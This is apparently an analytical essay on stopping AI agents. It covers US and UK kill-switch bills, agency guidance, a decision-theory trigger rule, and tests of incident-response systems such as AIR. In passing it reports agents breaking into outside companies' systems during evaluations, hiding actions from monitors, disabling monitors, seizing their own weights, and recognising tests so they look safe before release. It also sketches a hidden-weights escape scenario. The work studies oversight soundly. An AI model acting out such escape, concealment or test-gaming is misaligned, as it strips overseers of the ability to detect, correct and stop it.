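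The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The bill covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a company in the year it launches its first big model, when the model may be least understood. A developer that publishes its weights for download, without hosting the model, might also be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security could close both gaps, because the bill requires it to revise the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, taking into account how developers release their weights.

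Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The third is the most useful for everyday conduct failures because it lets a company cut off one customer's runaway agent without stopping other customers' agents.

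The bill also describes graduated measures for when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow the model down, limit access or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down. It might also move an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. When the department writes its rules, it must "consider" requiring companies to be able to do these things, but it could decide against a backup requirement, for example. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

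The duty to consider disruption applies when rules are written, and the bill does not repeat it for emergency orders, where the stakes are higher. If the department determines, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred, it may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". A careful official would also weigh the damage that the stop itself might do, but the bill does not require this.

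The company must carry out an order. As soon as practicable, it must also preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify operators and users where it can, and confirm that it has complied, which the government then checks. A bank whose payment agent runs on the model might therefore hear about the order only after the agent had stopped.

A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, which stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request is treated as denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Penalties reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, the higher penalty is about 15 times its daily income from the model. The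 bill does not specify what a company must show before an order ends, or who decides whether it has shown enough.

### What counts as a covered incident

Four kinds of event count. The first is interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The second is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The third is a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

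Only the second of these sets a minimum level of harm. An office agent that hides one failed step from its monitor would arguably qualify, and so might an agent that follows instructions planted by an attacker, because nobody at the company intended that goal. The proportionality requirement would limit what the department could order, but not how often the 15-day reporting duty applied.

In another respect the trigger is narrow, because an emergency order requires an incident that has already occurred. A capability finding alone would not be enough. Lieu's office nevertheless presents H.R. 9917 as an answer to both of the summer's best-known cases, the Hugging Face break-in and the two Anthropic models. The Anthropic case was about capability, so the government would still have needed another law to shut the models down.

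The break-in does not fit well either, because the bill counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that OpenAI said "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", and the model that carried out most of the attack was unreleased. The break-in could arguably still count, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's live servers were not part of any environment that OpenAI controlled. But the bill does not say that "other structured testing" must take place in a controlled environment, and the test was still running when the agents got in.

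The loss-of-control definition is a further obstacle because it requires an unintended goal. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) points out that the models were pursuing a goal their owners had set, which was to pass a test. Nobody intended the method they used. One could reply that entering another company's systems had become a goal of its own, but a court might not agree.

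A company that qualifies under the bill through its commercial models could arguably be answerable for its unreleased research models as well. A covered company must offer systems to third parties, but the definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of computing. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems offered to third parties.

The July break-in would probably not have been a covered incident. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Ted Lieu's office, describes three cases in which Claude models entered outside companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations because a vendor had wrongly left the models connected to the internet. Those cases probably would not have been covered either. If the department had decided that the July break-in was covered, OpenAI would have had reasonable grounds to appeal but would have had to obey during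 the appeal.

Some exclusion for tests is necessary. Evaluators deliberately provoke deception and resistance to shutdown, and developers would have a reason to test less if they had to report every time a test produced this behavior. SB 53 has a narrower exclusion. It makes a model's deception of its developer reportable only if it occurs outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Congress could instead exclude whatever stays inside the test environment, but not cases where an agent reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to take part. That would have covered both sets of incidents.

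Even then, the reporting deadline would have changed little, because OpenAI publicly disclosed the July break-in about ten days after it happened, within the 15 days the bill allows. Fifteen days is far too long for incidents that may still be spreading.

### Other proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, comes closer to addressing capability findings. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. The Secretary could act before harm occurred, and the power would cover development as well as products in use. But officials would have to predict a catastrophe and call it imminent, probably on evidence that the developer had produced.

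The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Part of the dispute is over a provision in the introduced bill that would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. In November its co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would preserve stricter state laws, but she had not yet published its text. A separate proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the national standards institute write guidelines for finding and controlling agents. These would add to the existing voluntary guidance, and the act would not give anyone the power to stop an agent.

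### The UK's bill and the shutdown clauses

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update Britain's rules for essential services and extend them to data centres, generally those with at least one megawatt of computing capacity, or ten if a business runs the centre only for itself. Clause 43 would let a minister direct regulated organisations to act when a security compromise threatens national security, including by "removing, disabling or modifying goods or facilities". TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026) records that the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick moved an amendment in February 2026 to name software explicitly.

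PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, told MPs that operators might have no way to switch off an AI system when this power was used. Nothing in the bill required them to be able to disable the system, or to keep a basic service going without it. The minister also has to consult the operator first where practicable, with an exception for national security but not for urgency. The group's most persuasive argument is that an operator with no fallback will be tempted to leave a faulty system running, because stopping it would cause an immediate and visible blackout, while leaving it on would only risk a disaster. PauseAI UK proposed requiring operators to maintain and periodically test both the means of disconnection and a reduced service, which makes sense whether or not one supports a general pause.

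The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would allow regulations that let a minister shut down a data centre or AI systems running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk to infrastructure, national security or human life. The amendment's supporters included Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. The Commons had not considered it by 3 June.

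Sobel's amendment is better than H.R. 9917 on what happens before and after a stop. Data centres would need secure communication channels and regular emergency exercises. Before restarting, they would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another. The minister would report to Parliament within seven days. If officials had stepped in to enforce a shutdown, the High Court could cancel the requirements or order compensation. But the amendment does not require a fallback, and closing an entire data centre would also cut off every unrelated business that uses it.

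In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. The government resisted, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Ministers were then exploring a narrower power to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

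Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment that the government tabled on 19 October is meant to help understand how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. In late November MPs debated the bill, which now included a clause on AI agents added by the Lords. In *Cyber security*, an opinion article for LBC, Miller objects that the clause covers incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, although many firms have never had such oversight. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

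### Voluntary guidance and commitments

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026. It is not binding, and formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC advises that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" quickly when an agent behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. The article also describes a government-backed assessment in July, in which researchers found 19 instances, across ten test runs, of agents taking action that involved real people or organisations. The worst was a failed attempt to tamper with an open-source software project.

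Much of the advice is about preparing in advance to stop an agent. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the centre wants each agent to have its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials, so that an operator can withdraw one agent's access without disturbing the others. The centre also recommends blocking network connections by default in higher-risk deployments and running the agent separately from the model that serves it. It says a named person should be responsible for the agent's operation. It warns firms against relying only on the safeguards built into a model, because agents and attackers can get around them.

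The centre names no trigger other than unexpected behaviour, and leaves each organisation to decide how much autonomy it can tolerate. This is reasonable for general advice, since an agent that sorts letters and one that releases funds need different thresholds. However, a firm can follow every recommendation and still not have agreed what to do when an alarm goes off.

Security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance in May. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) suggests considering whether an agent is needed at all, since simplifying or dropping a low-value repetitive task may be safer than automating it.

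The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could check that a shutdown mechanism works and that staff have practised using it. None of these steps gives the government the power to order a stop.

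### A research proposal for matching the response to the severity

H.R. 9917 would require a proportionate response but does not include a scale for judging what is proportionate. Gruetzemacher offers a scale in a research proposal, which no government has adopted. The scale divides incidents into three classes and gives separate measures for accidents and for systems that work against their operators.

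| Class | What the incident justifies | If the system works against its operators | If the failure is accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No significant limits on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Cutting networks and access to computing power, with international coordination | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks |
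| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Shutting off power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Class 0 covers nearly everything an ordinary business might face, up to closing a single data centre. The jump to Class 1 is large, because an incident that has spread beyond one site has probably reached many. Each higher class requires a higher level of authority. Gruetzemacher generally rejects automatic triggers at Class 2, because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

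Under the proposal, officials should also remove the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise the system may resume. A hostile system might have hidden pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a program that reassembles them when news reports suggest that restrictions are easing. This scenario is speculative, but the milder advice, to restart in a limited "safe mode" while checks continue, would suit any agent.

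The ladder is more useful for preparing measures and assigning authority than for deciding when to act. It defines each class by the response that the incident deserves, so an official has to judge how drastic a measure is warranted before classifying the incident. Gruetzemacher also leaves detection and verification outside the framework.

### The dispute over government stop powers

Supporters of a government power can point out that officials turned to an export law in June because they had nothing better, and that a company that stops on its own puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that carry on. A statute can set out the procedure, the appeal and the penalties in advance, and apply them to every large developer. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports from companies have proved insufficient and that governments need mandatory reporting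 and well-defined powers to respond before the next major incident. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs H.R. 9917, says that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers and release products faster. This is plausible where the customers are banks and hospitals, but he offers no evidence for it.

Vague triggers are the most immediate problem. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response, and the bills have not set good ones. H.R. 9917 would cover trivial acts of concealment but probably not the break-in that made the bill famous. If the trigger is vague, officials may hesitate in a real emergency because they are unsure of their authority, or they may use the power against a company for reasons that have little to do with safety.

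The objection behind the British government's reply to Lord Clement-Jones is that a shutdown could cause collateral damage. PauseAI UK favours shutdown powers, but it gives the best example of such damage. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks and costing Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5 billion or more. The crash did not involve AI, but a sudden order to stop a widely used model could cause a similar failure in every business that had no substitute ready. Such an order could also cause damage in other countries. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Mark Boost of the British cloud company Civo warns that reliance on foreign technology already gives other countries a kill switch over British infrastructure. Boost has a commercial interest because he sells a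 domestic alternative, but an American order under H.R. 9917 could stop a model on which British services depend, and the bill gives their operators no say.

A government can make a company shut down a model on its own servers, but it can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded to their own machines, or a foreign company's model hosted abroad. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports that the UK's Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a related argument in early December against domestic AI legislation in general. He said that no single country could pass a law to deal with systems developed mainly in the United States and China, and that trying might lose Britain access to them. This argument is stronger against a British power to shut down models than against an American one, because most of the leading developers are within reach of American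 law. It doesn't count against requiring British operators to be able to disconnect the agents they use.

The proposals combine two measures that should be judged separately: a duty to keep a working stop mechanism, practise using it and have a fallback ready, and a power to order a stop. The duty imposes a comparatively small burden, helps with accidents as well as attacks, and doesn't require a definition of catastrophe. The power does require one, and it is safe to use only where the duty has already been met. H.R. 9917 makes the stop mechanism compulsory but leaves the fallback to the department's discretion, even though the fallback most affects how much harm a stop order would cause.

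## How a trigger level is worked out

The policies and bills describe events that should lead to a response, but seldom specify how sure anyone must be before stopping an agent. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to calculate this from the chance *p* that an alarm is true, the loss *L* if a real failure continues, and the loss *C* from a needless stop.

### The stopping rule

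If the operator ignores an alarm, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If the operator stops the agent, the stop is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the trigger level. Doctors have had the same rule since the 1970s for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) derives the rule from four losses. For an agent, these are the losses from stopping it or leaving it running, when it is faulty and when it is sound. *L* is the extra loss from leaving a faulty agent running instead of stopping it, and *C* is the extra loss from stopping a sound one instead of leaving it running.

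The trigger level depends on the stakes, so it has to change when they do. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls a system "mis-built" if its operators cannot adjust the threshold as the stakes rise. If a firm raises an agent's payment limit from $500 to $50,000, it should lower the trigger level that day, even though neither the agent nor the monitor has changed.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are unsafe. (All the figures are invented.) The monitor catches 90% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. On an average day it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so *p*, the probability that an alarm is true, is 9 in 1,009, or about 0.9%. It is this low because safe runs outnumber unsafe ones by almost 10,000 to one.

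Let *L* be $2 million. If a needless stop costs $5,000, the trigger level is 0.25%, and the company should stop a run whenever the alarm sounds. It would spend about $5 million a day on needless stops and avoid $18 million in losses. If a needless stop costs $100,000, the trigger level is 4.8%, and the alarm is too weak to justify a stop. Stopping every flagged run would cost about $100 million a day to avoid the same $18 million in losses.

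Catching all ten unsafe runs would raise *p* only to 1%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of safe runs would raise it to about 8%, enough to make the $100,000 stop worthwhile. *RESCUE* (2026), which studies alarms for AI-controlled robots, derives a break-even false-alarm rate, above which a stopping rule is worse than never intervening. By the same reasoning, the break-even rate here is 0.18% of safe runs for the $100,000 stop and 3.6% for the $5,000 stop.

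Test results can make a monitor look much better than this. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of a detector's flags were correct, but 144 of the 165 test runs were failures. The paper states that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates and recommends choosing the threshold by how many alerts staff can handle. At ten minutes each, the 1,009 alarms in the example would occupy 21 people for an eight-hour shift. Workload matters, but a threshold based on workload alone ignores *L* and may exclude alarms that justify stopping the agent.

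The false-alarm rate must also be measured for the unit the operator will stop, whether that is a single call or a whole run. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if a monitor wrongly flags 5% of safe steps, a safe run of ten independent steps has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in the same runs, so somewhat fewer runs are flagged. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a 5% rate per call led to flags in 59% of episodes, compared with 69% if the flags had been independent. If the 1% rate in the example applied to each step of a 20-step run, there would be about 18,000 false alarms a day, *p* would fall to about 0.05%, and even the $5,000 stop would not be worth making. A firm that halts whole runs therefore needs a stricter threshold than one that sends single calls to a reviewer.

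### When a stop averts only part of the loss

The rule assumes that stopping the agent averts all of *L*, but some payments may already have gone out, or a program that the agent launched may keep running. If a stop averts only a fraction *f* of the loss, the trigger level rises to *C* / (*C* + *fL*). For the $5,000 stop, the level is 0.5% if the stop averts half the loss and 1% if it averts a quarter. The alarm exceeds the first level but not the second, and the stop is worthwhile only if it averts at least 28% of the loss.

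*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives a medical version in which the treatment does the same harm whether or not the patient is ill. For an agent, stopping then does harm *C* even when the alarm is true, and the trigger level becomes *C* / (*fL*). The two formulas give nearly the same answer when *fL* is much larger than *C*.

The calculation should count each uncertainty only once. Suppose *p* is the chance that a flagged run is unsafe, and *L* is the average loss from an unsafe run. If one unsafe run in ten does $20 million of damage and the rest do none, *L* is $2 million, which already accounts for the unsafe runs that do no damage. An operator who also reduces *p* to the chance of actual damage will stop the agent too rarely.

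### Why a laboratory and a payments department should respond differently

Suppose the $5,000 stop is in a laboratory, where it wastes some computing time, and the $100,000 stop is in a payments department, where it delays wages and supplier payments. Either operator could instead restrict the agent by holding its riskiest actions for approval. Suppose this averts 60% of the loss and costs $2,000 when needless. The expected gain from a response is *pfL* − (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the probability that the response is needed, *f* is the fraction of the loss it averts, *L* is the loss without a response, and *C* is the cost of a needless response.

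| Response to one alarm | Share of loss averted | Cost if needless | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the laboratory agent | 100% | $5,000 | $12,900 |
| Shut down the payment agent | 100% | $100,000 | −$81,300 |
| Restrict either agent | 60% | $2,000 | $8,700 |

The laboratory should shut down its agent and the payments department should restrict its agent, although the alarm and the possible loss, *L*, are the same. Shutting down the payment agent becomes better than doing nothing once *L* passes about $11 million, and better than restricting it once *L* passes about $27 million.

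A good fallback lowers *C*, which makes stronger responses easier to justify. *CURA* (2026) tests alarms for agents that operate a computer. It reports that halting flagged runs outright cut the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%. Handing those runs over instead avoided the loss.

### What a clean test record allows

Before release, a developer may have only a few hundred test runs, perhaps with no failures among them. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit, which at this confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*,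 drug-safety specialists apply this "rule of 3" to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

Even 300 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of 1%. At 100,000 runs a day, that could mean 1,000 unsafe runs, a hundred times as many as in the example. An agent with the example's true rate of 0.01% would have no failures in a 300-run test 97% of the time. To reduce the chance of such a false pass below 5%, the developer would need 29,956 clean runs, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026).

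These figures assume that the test runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, which makes the results correlated. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, Kaur estimates that a test carries about 29% of the information its size suggests. The 300 runs then count as roughly 88 independent runs, and the bound rises to about 3.4%. If the test tasks differ from the live ones, a test with no failures puts no limit on live failures unless the developer can show how the two are related. Outsiders also need to know *n* and how the developer rounded the result. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that without these details, a reported failure rate of 0% does not even establish that there were no failures.

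On a task with several stages, an agent's chance of eventually finishing depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous four-stage task on which an agent has failed ten times out of ten at every stage. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the stages it has completed, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. An agent that saves files or notes between attempts may keep much of its progress.

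A developer who checks the results after every batch, and stops testing once they seem good enough, is more likely to get a pass by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs an upper bound on the chance that the next run will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The bound holds however often the developer checks. It covers only new kinds of failure because the developer can fix or plan for the ones it already knows.

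The stopping rule also applies to the release decision. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. Before release, clean tests must shift those odds to 100 to 1 in favor of the model being safe. This takes 915 clean prompts if the test has to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 92,097 if it has to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

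### Levels for restricting, stopping and restarting

Restriction is usually less disruptive than shutdown, so it can have a lower trigger level. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) proposes pausing the system for independent review at one level and ending all related runs at a higher one. The operator would set both levels before the work begins and test how disruptive false stops would be. In the example, every alarm could restrict the payment agent while a separate check examines the run. If that check confirms 8 of the 9 true alarms and 50 of the 1,000 false ones, *p* rises to 14% for the confirmed alarms, well above the 4.8% needed for a shutdown.

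Payments law already has a tiered trigger for fraud. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's payment rules, lets firms skip some identity checks on low-risk payments while fraud stays below a reference rate. A firm that exceeds the rate must tell the authorities how it will bring fraud down. If it exceeds the rate for two consecutive quarters, it must immediately stop using the exemption for that type and size of payment. Waiting two quarters prevents a brief spike in fraud from ending the exemption, but it would be far too slow for a runaway agent.

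After only a few runs, a count of failures is easier to use than a rate. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the protocol for a trial in multiple sclerosis, sets a 4% ceiling on serious adverse events. Investigators must consider whether to continue if there are two such events among 13 to 27 patients, three among 28 to 44, or ten among 158 to 177. At each of these counts, there is at least a 90% probability that the true rate is above 4%. A firm piloting an agent could prepare a table of such counts for its first few hundred runs.

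Some single events should trigger a stop whatever the failure rate. Suppose agents try to disable their monitor in half of all unsafe runs but only one in a million safe ones. There would be five such attempts from unsafe runs on an average day and 0.1 from safe ones, so *p* is 98%. An attempt that succeeds is worse, because the operator can no longer estimate *p* at all. *RATION* (2026), a proposed access-control system for agents, similarly blocks any action that breaks an explicit rule, but when an agent's total activity merely passes a behavioural threshold, it holds the action and prompts the agent to reconsider.

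*RATION* then raises that threshold by half to avoid interrupting the agent again at the same level of activity. After five interventions, the threshold would be 7.6 times its original value. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues against automatic loosening because an attacker could provoke violations to relax the limits. It allows loosening only by a person or on evidence that builds up slowly. This design is safer for an agent that handles money, even though it will interrupt more legitimate work.

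Restarting an agent should require a lower probability of a fault than the level that triggered the stop. A firm that shuts an agent down when the probability passes 4.8% might restart it only after repairs and tests have brought the probability below 1%. With a single level, small changes in the estimate could stop and restart the agent repeatedly, and each interruption would cost the firm money. A stopped agent also raises no alarms, so their absence doesn't show that the fault has been fixed. The gap between the two levels can be wide if a fallback is doing the agent's work, because waiting then costs the firm little.

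### The race between harm and the stop

The sooner a stop takes effect, the more of the loss it averts. Raftari recommends comparing the shortest observed time to harm with the time needed for an alert, a decision and the stop itself. If the harm can come first, the operator has to block the action before it runs.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* models this as a race over the agent's successive attempts at a task. On each attempt, the agent may finish the task within its limits, stop safely by itself, or escape its limits, or a monitor may stop it. If none of these happens, it tries again until it runs out of permitted attempts. When the probabilities stay constant, the chance of an escape within *K* attempts is

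(*e* / *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ],

where *e* is the chance of escape on each attempt and *h* is the chance that the attempt ends the run in any of the four ways.

Suppose an agent cannot complete a task within its limits, never stops by itself, and has a 1% chance of escaping on each attempt. Without a monitor, the chance of escape is 9.6% over 10 attempts and 63% over 100. A monitor with a 4% chance of stopping the agent on each attempt reduces these figures to 8.0% and 20%, so it helps much more in long runs. To keep the chance of escape at or below 10%, the operator could allow 10 attempts without the monitor or 13 with it. A monitor that only records what happens does not change the chance of escape.

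The paper also splits *e* into two factors, the chance that the agent tries to cross a boundary and the chance that the attempt succeeds, so halving either one halves *e*. Training and instructions mainly reduce the number of attempts, while isolation and narrow permissions mainly reduce how many succeed. Even a small *e* adds up across many agents. If ten agents run independently and each has an 8% chance of escape, the chance that at least one escapes is 57%. If they share an environment or exchange information, that chance could be anywhere from 8% to 80%.

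The paper's record of 22 incidents cannot supply the probabilities the model needs. In 20 of them, an agent had an effect outside its permitted scope, but the reports omit how many earlier attempts there were and how many the boundary blocked. An agent that rarely tried to cross a weak boundary would therefore look the same as one that constantly tested a strong one. Nine reports leave it unclear whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits. Most of the reports about evaluations give no detection date, so they cannot show how quickly monitors detect incidents. None of the 102 published evaluations that the paper audits records everything the model requires. Until developers publish such data, the model is useful for comparing controls under stated assumptions but not for predicting how often agents will escape.

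### Unknown losses, changing agents and recognised tests

For the worst failures, *L* may be unknown or have no upper limit. As *L* grows, the trigger level approaches zero, so that any alarm would justify any stop. By the same arithmetic, nobody should run the agent at all. Nixon and colleagues avoid estimating *L* by asking how many times larger than *C* it would need to be to justify a stop. The answer is (1 − *p*)/*p*, or about 111 in the example. Staff who cannot estimate the harm from a break-in at another company may still agree that it would be more than 111 times as bad as losing an afternoon's work.

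An operator can also cap the probability of a large loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that act on stored information, permits an action only if its expected loss is acceptable and the chance of exceeding a set loss is small enough. Restrictions also help by limiting *L* itself. For example, an agent that can pay out at most $50,000 a day cannot lose $2 million in a day through payments.

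The value of *p* changes whenever the agent or its work changes. When *CURA* applied an alarm threshold to a different agent, the false-alarm rate tripled. In the example, that would reduce *p* to 0.3%, barely enough to justify the $5,000 stop. The operator therefore has to remeasure the rate after each change. Gao calculates that certifying a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate takes at least 59 independent safe cases. One of the paper's experiments had only 23, too few even for a 10% rate, so the procedure set no threshold.

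Missed failures are harder to measure. In the example, the monitor misses about one unsafe run a day, and an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs would have only a 1% chance of finding it. The company would have to plant known failures and count how many the monitor catches, and this works only if the planted failures resemble real ones.

An agent that recognises a test can behave well until release, and the 3/*n* bound then applies only to its behaviour in tests. However many runs there are, clean results are evidence of safety only if an unsafe agent would have been more likely to fail. Kaur recommends first trying the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability. If a testing campaign exposes 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, a single clean campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts testing for a harm rate of 0.1%. However,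 the new model may recognise tests better than the one used to check the method. An operator that suspects this should give clean tests little weight and rely on limits that hold however the agent behaves, such as a spending cap the agent cannot change.

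## Controlled tests of alarms and automatic responses

To use the stopping rule, an operator needs to know how often an alarm is right, how much of the loss a stop prevents and how much legitimate work it interrupts. Researchers can measure some of these numbers in controlled tests, where they deliberately make agents fail, or put them in situations where failure is easy, and record what the alarm and the response do. Most tests cover only one step, such as whether a monitor detects the failure.

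### AIR: detection, repair and prevention in one system

The fullest test is in *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), which describes software of the same name that checks for an incident after each step an agent takes. Developers write the rules in ordinary English, and each rule names the tool that triggers it, the condition to check for and the remedy. In one example, an agent runs code that copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. Running code triggers the rule, so the agent inspects the folder, finds the copy, deletes it and checks that no other sensitive files are exposed. AIR then ends the task and has the agent write a second rule, which blocks any later plan to copy system files into user folders.

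The researchers tested three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. A coding agent received 750 risky tasks in 25 categories. An agent in a simulated home received 250 tasks with hazards such as fire and electric shock, and a web-browsing agent received 210 with dangers such as phishing and fraud. The agents refused some tasks and could not do others, so a task counted only if the agent caused an incident. People judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked.

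| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and undone | Recurrence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 classed as reversible | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The researchers classed the other 445 coding incidents, in 18 of the 25 categories, as irreversible. Some clearly were, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online. But most involved flawed code, such as a predictable random seed, which somebody could presumably rewrite before anyone used it. The true share of irreversible coding incidents is therefore probably well below the 78% that these figures imply.

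The detection figures are also unclear for one category, in which the agent was supposed to write code that lacked a default case. The paper reports 30 incidents and 19 detections, and attributes the gap to the agent often failing to produce the bug. By the paper's definition, tasks without the bug should not have counted as incidents, so either the detector missed 11 real bugs or the incident count is too high.

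When the researchers removed the prewritten remedy and left the agent to work out its own repair, success fell from 92% to 81% in the simulated home and from 98% to 77% in the browser, and repairs took about 30% longer. GPT-5 could also write the rules, but detection rates were somewhat lower for the coding and browser agents, and some of its remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. A firm that wants automatic repair should therefore have a person check each remedy before the agent needs it.

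To test prevention, the researchers ran a sample of risky tasks three times, adding blocking rules after each incident. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none for the coding agent, from 67 to 5 and then to 2 in the simulated home, and from 8 to 1 and then to none in the browser. The coding agent needed only nine rules, so each covered several tasks. Because each round repeated the same tasks, this is a better test of preventing known incidents than new ones.

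AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. The household tasks were a fair test because they closely resembled the dangerous ones. In one, the agent had to microwave a potato, whereas the dangerous version used a fork. The browser agent failed 27 of its 35 tasks for reasons unrelated to AIR, so it may often have stopped before reaching a step that could cause a false alarm. The researchers did not report a false-alarm test for the coding agent. Even if all 85 tasks are counted as valid tests, the results are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.5%. That rate is just low enough to justify the $5,000 laboratory stop in the earlier example, but about 19 times too high for the $100,000 payments stop.

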